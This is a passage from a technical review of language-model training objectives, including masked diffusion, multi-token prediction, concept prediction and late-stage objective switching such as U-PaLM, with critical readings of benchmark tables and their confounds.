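| Next-token, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

Masked diffusion was clearly better than next-token training with ordinary weight decay, but the two were about equal with strong weight decay. The remaining difference doesn't prove that next-token training is better, because the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the quantity that the next-token loss measures exactly. But next-token training needed far less computation to reach that result, since the tuned models made 16 or 32 passes over the data, while the diffusion runs were set to last 500 or 800.

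Weight decay may not account for all of the drop in the next-token models' loss from 3.88 to 3.42, because Xu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes. For masked diffusion, they changed only the weight decay, and the loss fell from 3.60 to 3.48.

The experiment in the last row of the table tests whether random masking still helps once weight decay is strong. The training loss for each text is the ordinary next-token loss plus 0.4 times the next-token loss on a copy with up to half its tokens masked. Attention stays causal, and the model predicts the next token at every position in both the original and the copy. Because some of the preceding tokens in the copy are masked, the model can't rely as much on exact phrases it has memorised. Chen and colleagues had delayed overfitting in a similar way by replacing some input tokens with random ones.

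Masked inputs slightly lowered the loss at every model size and with all five random seeds. The average reduction grew from 0.006 for the smallest model, which has 72 million parameters, to about 0.03 for the two largest. By extrapolating to infinitely large models, Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The method takes two passes through the network for each batch, so it suits developers who are limited more by data than by compute.

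The effect on benchmarks is less certain. At 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on BoolQ rose from 45.1% to 55.3%. However, guessing on its yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so the gain reflects how the first model answered more than what the second one understood. On science questions (SciQ), accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.0%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points for each score. The other accuracy scores changed by less than a point.

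These results suggest that better regularisation could give next-token training much of the benefit that Samuel and Charpentier obtained from masked diffusion. Their models used a weight decay of 0.1, which was too weak here, but the settings aren't directly comparable because they used a different optimiser and a much higher learning rate, which strengthens the effect of weight decay. GPT-BERT's results also suggest that regularisation matters. The model was trained with dropout, which randomly switched off a tenth of its internal signals, and in causal mode it did best with next-token shares equivalent to at least 50 passes over the data, well above the limit of 32 in the later experiments.

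No study has compared a dual-objective model with a next-token model after tuning the regularisation of both. Such a comparison should also include several model sizes. Samuel and Charpentier expect their weights to hold for larger models because earlier work found that overfitting doesn't depend on size. But Xu and colleagues found that larger models generally needed fewer passes and stronger weight decay. That casts doubt on using one $\alpha$ for all sizes, although the growing gain from masked inputs suggests that masking could matter more in large models.

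### Joint training at 8 billion parameters

Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, combined the objectives in NVIDIA models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They started from Ministral3, a family of finished next-token models, and trained them on another 1 trillion tokens of next-token prediction. They then switched to both objectives for 300 billion tokens, using the loss

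$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}.$$

Here the weight applies to the diffusion loss, which is usually larger than the next-token loss, so a weight of 0.3 brings the two to a similar scale. This weight isn't directly comparable to the 1/64 that Samuel and Charpentier recommend for masked diffusion.

The diffusion part divides the text into blocks and masks tokens within each block. A masked token can attend to its whole block and to the unmasked text of earlier blocks, but not to later blocks. During training, the network processes a masked copy and a clean copy of each text together, which doubles the input length. The clean copy has causal attention, so it provides both the context for the masked blocks and the next-token loss in the same pass.

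To choose the weight, Fu and colleagues ran shorter experiments, training the 8-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens after its stage of pure next-token training. The table shows average scores on six programming and mathematics tests. The average for pure next-token training is calculated from its individual scores.

| Weight of the diffusion loss | Next-token mode | Diffusion mode |
|---|---|---|
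| 0 (next-token only) | 70.1 | – |
| 0.1 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| 0.2 | 70.5 | 68.6 |
| 0.3 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| 0.5 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| 1.0 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Diffusion only | – | 62.8 |

Next-token training helps the diffusion mode. In Fu and colleagues' step-by-step ablation, adding the next-token loss raised the diffusion score from 62.8 to 70.3, the largest gain from any single change. They argue that masked diffusion alone wastes capacity on learning to predict tokens in every possible order, and that next-token training keeps the model close to the natural order of language. The earlier stage of pure next-token training raised the score by 5.7 points, but it also added 1 trillion tokens of training, so the gain doesn't show that the order of the objectives matters.

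The evidence that masked diffusion helps the next-token mode is much weaker. A diffusion loss weight of 0.1 scored 1.4 points lower than no diffusion loss, a weight of 0.2 scored slightly higher, and a weight of 0.3 scored half a point higher. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so differences of a point are probably due to chance. The drop at a weight of 1.0 is larger and may be real.

On a wider set of ten tests, the next-token mode averaged 72.6 with the diffusion loss and 72.5 without it. After instruction tuning on 45 billion tokens, the averages were 63.6 and 63.2. This second difference depends on two more correct answers in AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition. Without that test, the model trained with diffusion would be about 0.3 points behind. It scored 4.2 points higher than the other model on a set of programming problems and 3.0 points lower on a test of following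 exact instructions. The results support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that adding masked diffusion preserves accuracy in next-token mode, but they don't show an improvement, especially since equal numbers of training tokens probably meant more computation for the joint model.

The finished 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 71.9 in next-token mode, compared with 66.8 for the Ministral3 model it started from and 71.6 for Qwen3-8B, a next-token model from Alibaba. The lead over Ministral3 is weak evidence about the effect of the objective, because the new model was trained on 1.3 trillion additional tokens, most of them with next-token prediction alone.

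### Faster decoding

For large models with plenty of training text, the main benefit of the mixture so far is faster generation. A next-token model needs one pass through the network for every token it generates. When a server handles only a few requests, much of each pass is spent loading the model's weights from memory, so producing several tokens per pass adds little time.

In diffusion mode, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model produced an average of 2.6 tokens per pass and scored 63.2, against 63.6 in next-token mode. The model can also combine the two modes by drafting a block of tokens in diffusion mode, checking them in next-token mode, and keeping the draft up to the first disagreement. This raised the reported average to 6.0 tokens per pass, with a score of 62.8.

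That figure probably counts the draft and the check as one step. On a separate speed benchmark, Fu and colleagues report 6.8 accepted tokens per round but only 3.4 per pass, because each round takes two passes. The lower number fits the measured speed-up over next-token mode, which was up to 3.3 times for a single request on one type of processor. They recommend ordinary next-token decoding when there are many simultaneous requests, because the processor is already busy.

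Fu and colleagues also estimated how fast the diffusion mode could be with a perfect rule for choosing which predictions to keep. With blocks of 32 tokens, it could accept 7.6 tokens per step, compared with about 3 under the current rule, which keeps the predictions with the highest probability. However, the model's accuracy was lower with blocks of 32 tokens (61.8) than with blocks of 8 (65.4), so part of that potential speed would come with lower quality.

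*DiCALM* (Le, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) separates speed from accuracy more directly in a smaller experiment. It fine-tuned next-token models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters in two ways, using the same instruction data. One version was trained on next-token prediction alone and generated one token at a time. The other was trained on both objectives, generated text in diffusion mode, and was about 1.4 times as fast on average at both sizes.

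At 1.2 billion parameters, the joint version scored 0.8 to 1.8 points lower on all four tests that required longer answers, including 60.7% instead of 62.6% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. It scored higher on three multiple-choice tests, but some of those results are hard to interpret. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, accuracy rose from 14.7% to 20.2%, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because the models failed to give answers in a form the scoring could recognise. Le and colleagues also sped up the model by letting it accept less certain predictions. On a test of following instructions, lowering the required probability from 0.9 to 0.5 increased the speed-up from 1.5 to 2.2 times but reduced the score from 18.8 to 15.5.

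*Zarya* (Sinev, Koziev and Leshchuk, 2026) shows that joint training doesn't require bidirectional attention. The method divides each answer into short stretches, masks some of them and moves the masked ones to the end. If "for inviting" is masked in "Thank you for inviting me to your party", the input becomes "Thank you me to your party" followed by two masks. With causal attention, the model can still fill the masks using the words that originally followed the gap. It can also reuse its stored calculations for finished text, which is difficult with bidirectional attention.

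Sinev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 38 billion tokens, weighting the two losses equally. The stretches grew from 2 to 64 tokens during training. They report scores only for the smallest model, which solved 26.5% of the GSM8K problems when given five worked examples. They report neither decoding speed nor a comparison with a next-token model fine-tuned on the same data, so it is unclear whether the method improved accuracy or speed.

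## Predicting several future tokens as an added objective

Multi-token prediction trains a model to draft several tokens at once without changing the training text or the causal attention. At every position, the model predicts the next token as usual, and extra output layers predict one or more of the tokens after it. The Nemotron models can also draft several tokens at once, but only because they also trained on masked text. Other mixtures divide the text among objectives or change the model's input, whereas multi-token prediction adds losses to every example.

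With $K$ extra predictions at each position, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_k, \qquad \mathcal{L}_k = -\sum_i \log p_i^{(k)}(x_{i+1+k}),$$

where $p_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th extra prediction at position $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra losses. Nearly every token counts toward the loss $K+1$ times, each time from a different distance.

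An early version of this objective appeared in *ProphetNet* (2020), an encoder-decoder model that learned to predict the next few tokens at each step. It set records on two summarisation benchmarks after about a third as many pretraining epochs as the previous best model.

### Parallel heads and a sequential module

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2024), from Meta, applied the objective to decoder-only models. The network has a shared trunk, which processes the text once, and several heads, each a single transformer layer. Given "Thank you for", a model with four heads predicts "inviting", "me", "to" and "your" in parallel, so the head for "me" predicts without access to "inviting". All four losses have equal weight, which corresponds to $\lambda = K = 3$.

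DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, makes its extra prediction in sequence. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a small module combines the main model's output at "for" with the learned vector for the actual next word, "inviting", and then predicts "me". This is easier because the module has access to every word before its target. DeepSeek-V3 has one such module, so $K = 1$. In training, $\lambda$ was 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

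After training, developers can discard the extra heads or module and keep an ordinary next-token model. Any improvement in its answers must then come from changes in the shared layers.

Gloeckle and colleagues tentatively explain how the extra losses could improve those layers. Some tokens, such as the first word of a proof strategy, are choice points that determine much of what follows. From a position before a choice point, the tokens after it are also hard to predict, so a wrong guess about the choice raises several losses at once. For a model that predicts $n$ tokens, counting these loss terms gives a choice point a weight of $n(n+1)/2$ and an inconsequential token a weight of $n$. For four tokens, the weights are 10 and 4, while next-token prediction weights both equally.

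### Code results by model size

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. The table shows how often a single attempt solved a problem.

| Parameters | MBPP, next token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, next token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3B | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.6B | 4.7% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 1.3B | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
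| 3B | 11.1% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 6.7B | 23.9% | 26.0% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 13B | 26.0% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 15.8% |

The paper describes the gains at 13 billion parameters as 17% more problems solved on MBPP and 12% more on HumanEval. These are gains of 4.5 and 1.7 percentage points, respectively, and the HumanEval gain is only about three problems.

The comparison puts small models at a disadvantage. To keep the total number of parameters equal, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one trunk layer for every extra head. The extra heads are dropped at inference, which leaves a four-token model with three fewer layers than its baseline, a larger share of a small network than of a large one. This can't fully explain why small models do worse, since later experiments that kept the full trunk also found worse results in small models.

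More training reduced the advantage. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of code, predicting four tokens raised the MBPP score from 30.0% to 33.8%. With 1 trillion tokens, covering the same data four times, it raised the score from 40.7% to 43.1% and made no difference on HumanEval. Predicting eight tokens was worse than predicting four, except in a model that read text byte by byte. In that model, predicting eight bytes raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%, presumably because the next byte is often obvious from the last few.

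The results for ordinary language were mixed. Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of text and tested them on six standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Predicting two tokens matched the baseline, and predicting four was slightly worse. After fine-tuning on summarisation, both versions beat the baseline, by about half a Rouge-L point with 200 billion tokens of pretraining and by 0.3 points with 500 billion. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the two-token model was clearly better than the baseline after 200 billion tokens but worse after 500 billion. The four-token model was worse than the baseline in both cases.

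### Copying patterns from the prompt

Gloeckle and colleagues also tested induction, a simple form of learning from context. Induction means predicting "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Researchers have linked the attention heads that do this to in-context learning, because following a pattern set by examples requires carrying information forward in a similar way.

"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" trained models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on children's stories. In 100 test stories, the characters' names were replaced with random names of two tokens each. Once a name has appeared, the model can predict its second token only by copying it from the earlier mention. Up to 30 million parameters, next-token models learned this poorly or not at all, and models that predicted two tokens did far better. From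 100 million parameters, predicting two tokens no longer helped and slightly hurt performance.

When the researchers replaced nine tenths of the stories with books, the advantage disappeared in all but the smallest models. The extra loss thus helped small networks learn a mechanism that larger size or better data also produced. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the extra loss still helps with more complex reasoning from context. In their test on polynomial arithmetic, switching to multi-token prediction raised accuracy more than increasing model size from 30 to 100 million parameters. But that test also used small models, so it gives little evidence about in-context learning in large ones.

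### The DeepSeek-V3 ablation

DeepSeek tested its module on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smaller model has 15.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger has 228.7 billion parameters and was trained on 540 billion tokens. DeepSeek compared each model with one trained on the same data without the module, and removed the module before evaluation.

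| Test | Examples in prompt | Small, without | Small, with | Large, without | Large, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 3 | 39.0 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| MMLU | 5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 1 | 39.2 | 41.3 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Search questions (NaturalQuestions) | 5 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
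| HumanEval | 0 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| MBPP | 3 | 35.8 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 4 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |

The module improved 16 of the 18 scores, which is the best evidence that the objective can help large models. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the large model's average gain of 1.8 points falls to 0.9 without HumanEval. The score on MBPP, the other programming test, rose by only 0.6 points.

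Variation between runs may account for part of the gains. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes two more small models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, built to test how to distribute work among the experts. They apparently also lacked the extra module, yet scored 27.1 and 29.6 on GSM8K, compared with 25.4 for the baseline. The module's six-point gain would shrink to less than two if measured against the better of these models.

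The models with the module also used more computation in training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the ablation does not account for the additional training time. A baseline trained for the same time on more text might have closed some of the gap.

### The useful and noisy parts of the gradient

Why would an extra loss harm next-token prediction in small models? Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, traces the problem to the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights. Suppose an extra head predicts a token with the distribution $p$. When the main model reaches the position just before that token, it makes its own prediction $q$, with more text to go on. Writing $x$ for the token that actually appears (1 for that token, 0 for all others), and $W$ for the output layer that both predictions share, the gradient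 at the extra head is

$$W^\top(p - x) = W^\top(p - q) + W^\top(q - x).$$

The first term on the right pulls the head's prediction toward the main model's. This is self-distillation, in which one part of a model is trained to match another part's output. The second term is the error in the main model's prediction, which the next-token loss already corrects.

Suppose that after "Thank you for" the extra head gives "me" a probability of 0.2 as the second word ahead. After also reading "inviting", the main model gives "me" a probability of 0.6. The table shows the gradient on the score for "me", leaving out $W$. A negative gradient makes "me" more likely.

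| Word that actually appears | Whole gradient, $p-x$ | Self-distillation, $p-q$ | Remainder, $q-x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "me" | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Any other word | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The self-distillation part is the same in both cases, while the remainder depends on which word appeared. If "me" really follows 60% of the time, the remainder averages to zero and contributes only noise. As a model's predictions improve, the remainder contains less real error but still contains the noise.

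In Teoh's measurements, the remainder made up about 80% of the extra gradient that reached the trunk. Its signal-to-noise ratio was lower than that of the self-distillation part, by a factor that grew from 4.1 at 167 million parameters to 4.6 at 1.2 billion. A small step along the self-distillation part lowered the next-token loss, but a step along the remainder raised it.

Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, removes the remainder from the gradient sent to the extra heads and the trunk. Computing the self-distillation loss directly would require storing two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary for each extra prediction, so Soft-MTP instead subtracts the next-token gradient, which training has already computed, from the gradient of the extra loss. The shared output layer still learns from the actual tokens.

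Teoh trained models on 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text, with three extra predictions and $\lambda = 1$. Accuracy is the average of eight zero-shot benchmarks, and lower perplexity is better.

| Parameters | Perplexity: next token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP | Accuracy: next token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167M | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 | 47.4% | 46.8% | 46.9% |
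| 332M | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 | 50.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| 689M | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 | 54.8% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| 1.2B | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |

Soft-MTP improves on standard multi-token prediction at every size, but plain next-token training still predicts the web text best. At 1.2 billion parameters, Soft-MTP leads next-token training by 0.6 points in accuracy, which could be due to chance. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained next-token models of similar size with five random seeds, and the average score on another set of benchmarks had a spread of 0.7 points across seeds.

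After fine-tuning on mathematics or code with the next-token loss alone, the 1.2-billion-parameter Soft-MTP model scored 49.7% on GSM8K, compared with 47.7% for the next-token model. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 43.9% of HumanEval, compared with 39.0% for the next-token model. These gains are more substantial, but both models trained on the same number of tokens, and Soft-MTP's three extra heads required 26% more computation per token. Teoh's $\lambda$ is also much higher than DeepSeek's, which probably made the interference worse than it would be in practice. Soft-MTP still outperformed the standard method at all four weights tested, from 0.25 to 1.

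### Order, summaries and concepts as targets

Another possibility is that exact tokens are the wrong target. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting them several steps ahead is too hard to be useful. Their models learn to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. If "Thank you for" is followed by "inviting me to", the model should rank "inviting" first, then "me", then "to". Ranking "me" slightly too low incurs only a small loss. The method needs one extra output layer.

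Zuhri and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 104 billion tokens with each objective. Averaged over nine zero-shot benchmarks, order prediction scored 51.4%, next-token prediction 50.0%, Meta's method 49.2% and DeepSeek's 48.6%. More than half of order prediction's lead over next-token prediction comes from TriviaQA, where it scored 30.9% compared with 24.3%.

Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* that predicting a few extra tokens captures mostly short-range dependencies. They train an extra head to predict a compact summary of the longer future. In one version, the summary is a bag of words, which records the words that occur but not their order. In another, it is the internal state of a second model that reads the text from right to left.

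Czinczoll and colleagues tested the second version against other methods, using models of about 1.5 billion parameters and three seeds for every method except next-token training. Their method, LightMTP, predicts the model's own internal states a few positions later, so it needs no second model. The table shows the average over 22 general datasets and accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The Countdown column uses each method's best prediction range.

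| Training | General average | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 40.4 ± 0.7 | 46.4% ± 1.4 |
| Meta's parallel heads | 39.3 ± 0.7 | 58.1% ± 0.5 |
| DeepSeek's sequential modules | 35.8 ± 2.6 | 55.4% ± 0.4 |
| Summary of the future | 40.3 ± 0.4 | 34.9% ± 15.5 |
| LightMTP, all positions in its range | 40.3 ± 0.2 | 56.1% ± 1.4 |

The summary target preserved general ability but became unstable on Countdown late in training. Predicting exact tokens greatly improved planning but somewhat reduced general ability. DeepSeek's method did badly on the general tests here, which conflicts with DeepSeek's own ablation. The models here were much smaller, which may explain the conflict, but the wide spread between seeds also suggests a problem with the training settings. LightMTP kept most of the planning improvement with no measurable loss of general ability.

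Next-concept prediction goes further and changes the architecture. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) introduced the method and reported gains on 13 benchmarks. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) scaled it up to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens. The first 16 layers process individual tokens. The model averages their outputs over groups of four tokens to form "concepts", and eight further layers predict the next concept as a combination of entries from a learned codebook. The last 16 layers use this prediction to generate the tokens. The concept layers therefore remain in use after training, unlike the extra heads of multi-token prediction.

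After the first stage of pretraining, this concept model averaged 49.0%, compared with 46.6% for OLMo-3-7B, an open next-token model trained on the same data. A second stage on selected data reduced the lead to 0.6 points. The concept model also has more parameters and extra connections between layers. In an ablation over 200 billion tokens, the new layers, the connections and the concept loss each lowered the training loss, so the objective accounts for only part of the gain. A plain next-token model of the same size did slightly better than the concept model but needed more computation.

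### Faster decoding or a better model

The gain in speed is much better established than the gain in ability. If developers keep the extra heads, the heads can draft the next few tokens for the main model to check in one pass. The main model keeps only drafts that agree with its own predictions, so the output is as good as in ordinary decoding. Gloeckle and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models with four heads generated code 3.0 times as fast and ordinary text 2.7 times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that in practice the main model accepts 80 to 90% of the module's drafts, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a released model trained with three drafting layers that share weights, and reports an average accepted length of 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

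Better drafting also does not necessarily mean that a model has learned more about language. Among Zuhri and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained with DeepSeek's method produced the best drafts, with 3.0 accepted tokens per pass on Wikipedia text, but had the lowest benchmark average. The one trained with order prediction had the highest average but the worst drafts, with 1.5 accepted tokens per pass.

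Predicting several future tokens seems to improve ability on tasks that require looking ahead. Besides Countdown, Zuhri and colleagues tested small models on finding a route through a graph with several arms extending from the start. The first step is hard because the model must work out which arm contains the goal, whereas every later step follows that arm. With five arms of length three, the next-token model succeeded 19.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing an arm, while a model with four heads always succeeded. The gains on code at larger sizes fit this pattern. On general language benchmarks, the controlled comparisons up to 7 billion parameters show no reliable improvement from predicting exact tokens.

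If speed is the main benefit, developers might not need the objective in pretraining. Teoh notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped it in favour of a drafting model trained afterwards. Gloeckle and colleagues found that heads trained from the start draft much more accurately than heads added by simple fine-tuning, but drafting models have improved since. It is still unclear how well the newer ones work when the main model was not trained to predict later tokens.

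These experiments, like the infilling studies, didn't test matched models on the same tasks with and without worked examples, so they don't directly measure few-shot learning. DeepSeek's ablation used examples in eight of its nine tests, but the largest gain was on HumanEval, the only test without them.

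## Changing the objective late in training

When most of the training is over, developers can replace a model's objective with a new one or a mixture and continue training on unlabelled text. The Nemotron models went from next-token prediction to joint training with masked diffusion, while OpenMoE went from a mixture to next-token prediction alone.

The main advantage of changing the objective late in training is that it takes less compute. Comparing two objectives from scratch takes two full training runs, whereas continued pretraining adds a short stage to a run that often already exists. It also lets researchers compare a single model before and after the change. But the later version has also had more training, and often has a different learning rate and attention pattern. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers need to train a second copy of the model for the same number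 of additional steps without changing the objective.

### Switching between causal training and span corruption

Wang and colleagues switched the objective of their 4.8-billion-parameter decoders in both directions. They took a prefix decoder trained on 168 billion tokens of span corruption, gave it causal attention and continued with next-token prediction. It needed another 105 billion tokens to reach the loss that a causal decoder trained from scratch reached after 168 billion, a speed-up of 1.6 times. They also switched a causal decoder to span corruption, with bidirectional attention over the input. It needed 30% as many tokens as a new model, a speed-up of 3.3 times.

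These figures count only the tokens after the switch. A developer who wants only a causal model would need 273 billion tokens if they started with span corruption, instead of 168 billion with causal training alone. Switching saves tokens for a developer who wants both models, because the pair needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model if causal training comes first, and 1.6 times as many if span corruption does. Whether switching helps also depends on the architecture. When Wang and colleagues tried to turn an encoder-decoder into a causal decoder by giving the encoder an empty input, it did worse than a model trained from scratch, and they stopped the run.

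A lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers, so they ran another test. They trained the causal decoder on another 51 billion tokens, for a total of 219 billion, using either span corruption or, as a control, its old objective. They then fine-tuned every version on 13 billion tokens of T0's prompted tasks.

| Objective for the last 51 billion tokens | Attention over the input in fine-tuning | EleutherAI suite | T0 suite |
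|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | 51.3% | 52.1% |
| Causal | Bidirectional | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Span corruption | Bidirectional | 52.3% | 54.9% |

On the EleutherAI suite, span corruption added nothing beyond what bidirectional attention during fine-tuning provided, but on the T0 suite it added 2.9 points. The adapted model came within 0.3 points of a prefix decoder trained with span corruption for all 168 billion tokens, but scored well below the encoder-decoder's 60.6%. Wang and colleagues give no zero-shot scores for the adapted model before fine-tuning, so the effect of the switch on prompting without fine-tuning is unknown.

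### U-PaLM

Tay and colleagues applied the same idea to PaLM's largest version, which has 540 billion parameters and had been trained on 780 billion tokens. They continued training it for 20,000 steps of 32 sequences each, or about 1.3 billion tokens. By their count, this took 0.16% extra computation, and it ran on 512 processors for about five days. The new training was half prefix language modelling and half span corruption, on the same data as before. They also switched the model from causal attention to bidirectional attention over its input.

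| Test | PaLM | U-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought | 44.8 | 49.6 |
| School mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 45.9 | 49.9 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| Four commonsense tasks, zero-shot | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| The same four tasks, 62-billion-parameter models | 80.5 | 80.7 |

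Results improved on 21 of a wider set of 26 zero-shot and one-shot tasks. The 62-billion-parameter model received about 1% extra computation, a much larger share than the largest model did, so less additional training doesn't explain its near-zero change on commonsense tasks. SuperGLUE scores after fine-tuning rose from 89.5 to 91.4 for the 62-billion-parameter model and from 83.4 to 86.1 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

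Tay and colleagues also report gains on 19 of 21 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, with the average rising from 64.3 to 67.7. They chose some of these tasks because PaLM had scored close to chance on them. Scores on tasks chosen this way tend to rise when measured again, so this result probably overstates the improvement.

U-PaLM is one of the few experiments here that compare the same model on the same task with and without worked examples. On NaturalQuestions, its gain over PaLM was 0.5 points with no examples, 1.4 with one and 4.1 with several, so U-PaLM benefited more from examples than PaLM did. The 62-billion-parameter model shows the same tendency, with gains of 0.6 points without examples and 2.9 with several. The tendency is weaker on TriviaQA, where a loss of 0.5 points without examples became a gain of 0.6 with them. On LAMBADA it reversed, as the zero-shot score rose by 2.6 points and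 the one-shot score fell by 1.8. These results are some evidence that changing the objective improved in-context learning, but they cover only three tasks.

The extra training also taught the model to fill gaps. PaLM's vocabulary contained no gap markers, so Tay and colleagues reused its last 100 word fragments as markers. They show U-PaLM filling in a missing step of a numbered list, whereas PaLM ignored the marker and continued from the end. They didn't measure this ability on a benchmark.

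### How Tay and colleagues calculated the twofold saving

The paper's best-known claim is that U-PaLM reaches PaLM's final performance with about half the computation. To estimate this, Tay and colleagues applied the extra training to three checkpoints from PaLM's original run and compared average scores on the 26 tasks.

| Tokens before the switch | PaLM | U-PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| 182 billion | 62.7 | 64.1 |
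| 329 billion | 63.8 | 66.2 |
| 780 billion | 66.5 | 69.4 |

U-PaLM built on the 329-billion-token checkpoint scored 66.2, close to the finished PaLM's 66.5. That U-PaLM had used about 1,075 zettaFLOPs (a unit of total computation), while PaLM had used about 2,500, or 2.35 times as much. Tay and colleagues round this to a twofold saving, equal to 4.4 million processor-hours. The saving is hypothetical, because Google had already completed the full PaLM run, and the best U-PaLM was built on the fully trained model.

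The match also depends heavily on one small test. CB, which asks whether a text supports a statement, has only 56 questions. At 329 billion tokens, PaLM answered 27 correctly and U-PaLM answered 40, a difference that accounts for more than a third of the average gain at that checkpoint. PaLM's own CB score was lower at 780 billion tokens than at 182 billion, so CB is a poor measure of progress. Averages recalculated from the individual scores are about two points higher than the printed ones, but the differences between models are almost the same. Without CB, U-PaLM trails the finished PaLM by 1.1 points instead of 0.3. Interpolating between PaLM's checkpoints then gives a saving of roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times, which would still be large for 20,000 steps.

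### What else could explain U-PaLM's gains

Tay and colleagues compare U-PaLM only with checkpoints from PaLM's original training, and they report no run that gave PaLM the same extra steps with its old objective. The extra tokens alone can't explain the result, since PaLM improved by less than three points over 451 billion tokens, and at that rate another 1.3 billion would add about a hundredth of a point. But three other things changed or may have changed along with the objective.

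One is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Lowering it at the end of training often improves a model quickly. U-PaLM's rate fell from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$. Tay and colleagues found that a low constant rate worked about equally well, so the shape of the decline is unimportant, but that constant rate may also have been lower than PaLM's original rate, which they don't report. The possible drop matters most for the claimed compute savings, because the 329-billion-token checkpoint came from the middle of a run.

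Results from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest how large such an effect can be. They tested 610-million-parameter models just before and after a final 2,000 steps in which the learning rate fell and the objective stayed the same. After fine-tuning on question answering, the masked model's score rose from 57.9 to 62.8, about five times the gain its recent progress would have predicted for 2,000 steps. The causal model's score rose only from 42.0 to 42.1. The masked model's scores varied a lot between fine-tuning runs, and PaLM was a causal model, so the drop in learning rate might have contributed much or almost nothing.

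Bidirectional attention is a more likely contributor. Tay and colleagues suggest it as the reason for U-PaLM's gains on tasks such as following a list of movements and deciding whether they lead back to the start. It would also fit the growing gain on NaturalQuestions, since each worked example gives the model more text to read in both directions. Samuel and Charpentier's dual-objective models also benefited from bidirectional attention. In a different setting, *PreDiff-LM* (2026) tests the changes in objective and attention pattern separately while converting GPT-2 Medium to masked diffusion. Changing only the objective gave a perplexity of 42.8, changing only the attention pattern gave 28.7, and changing both gave 26.9. A version of U-PaLM trained for 20,000 steps on prefix language modelling alone would have been a useful control.

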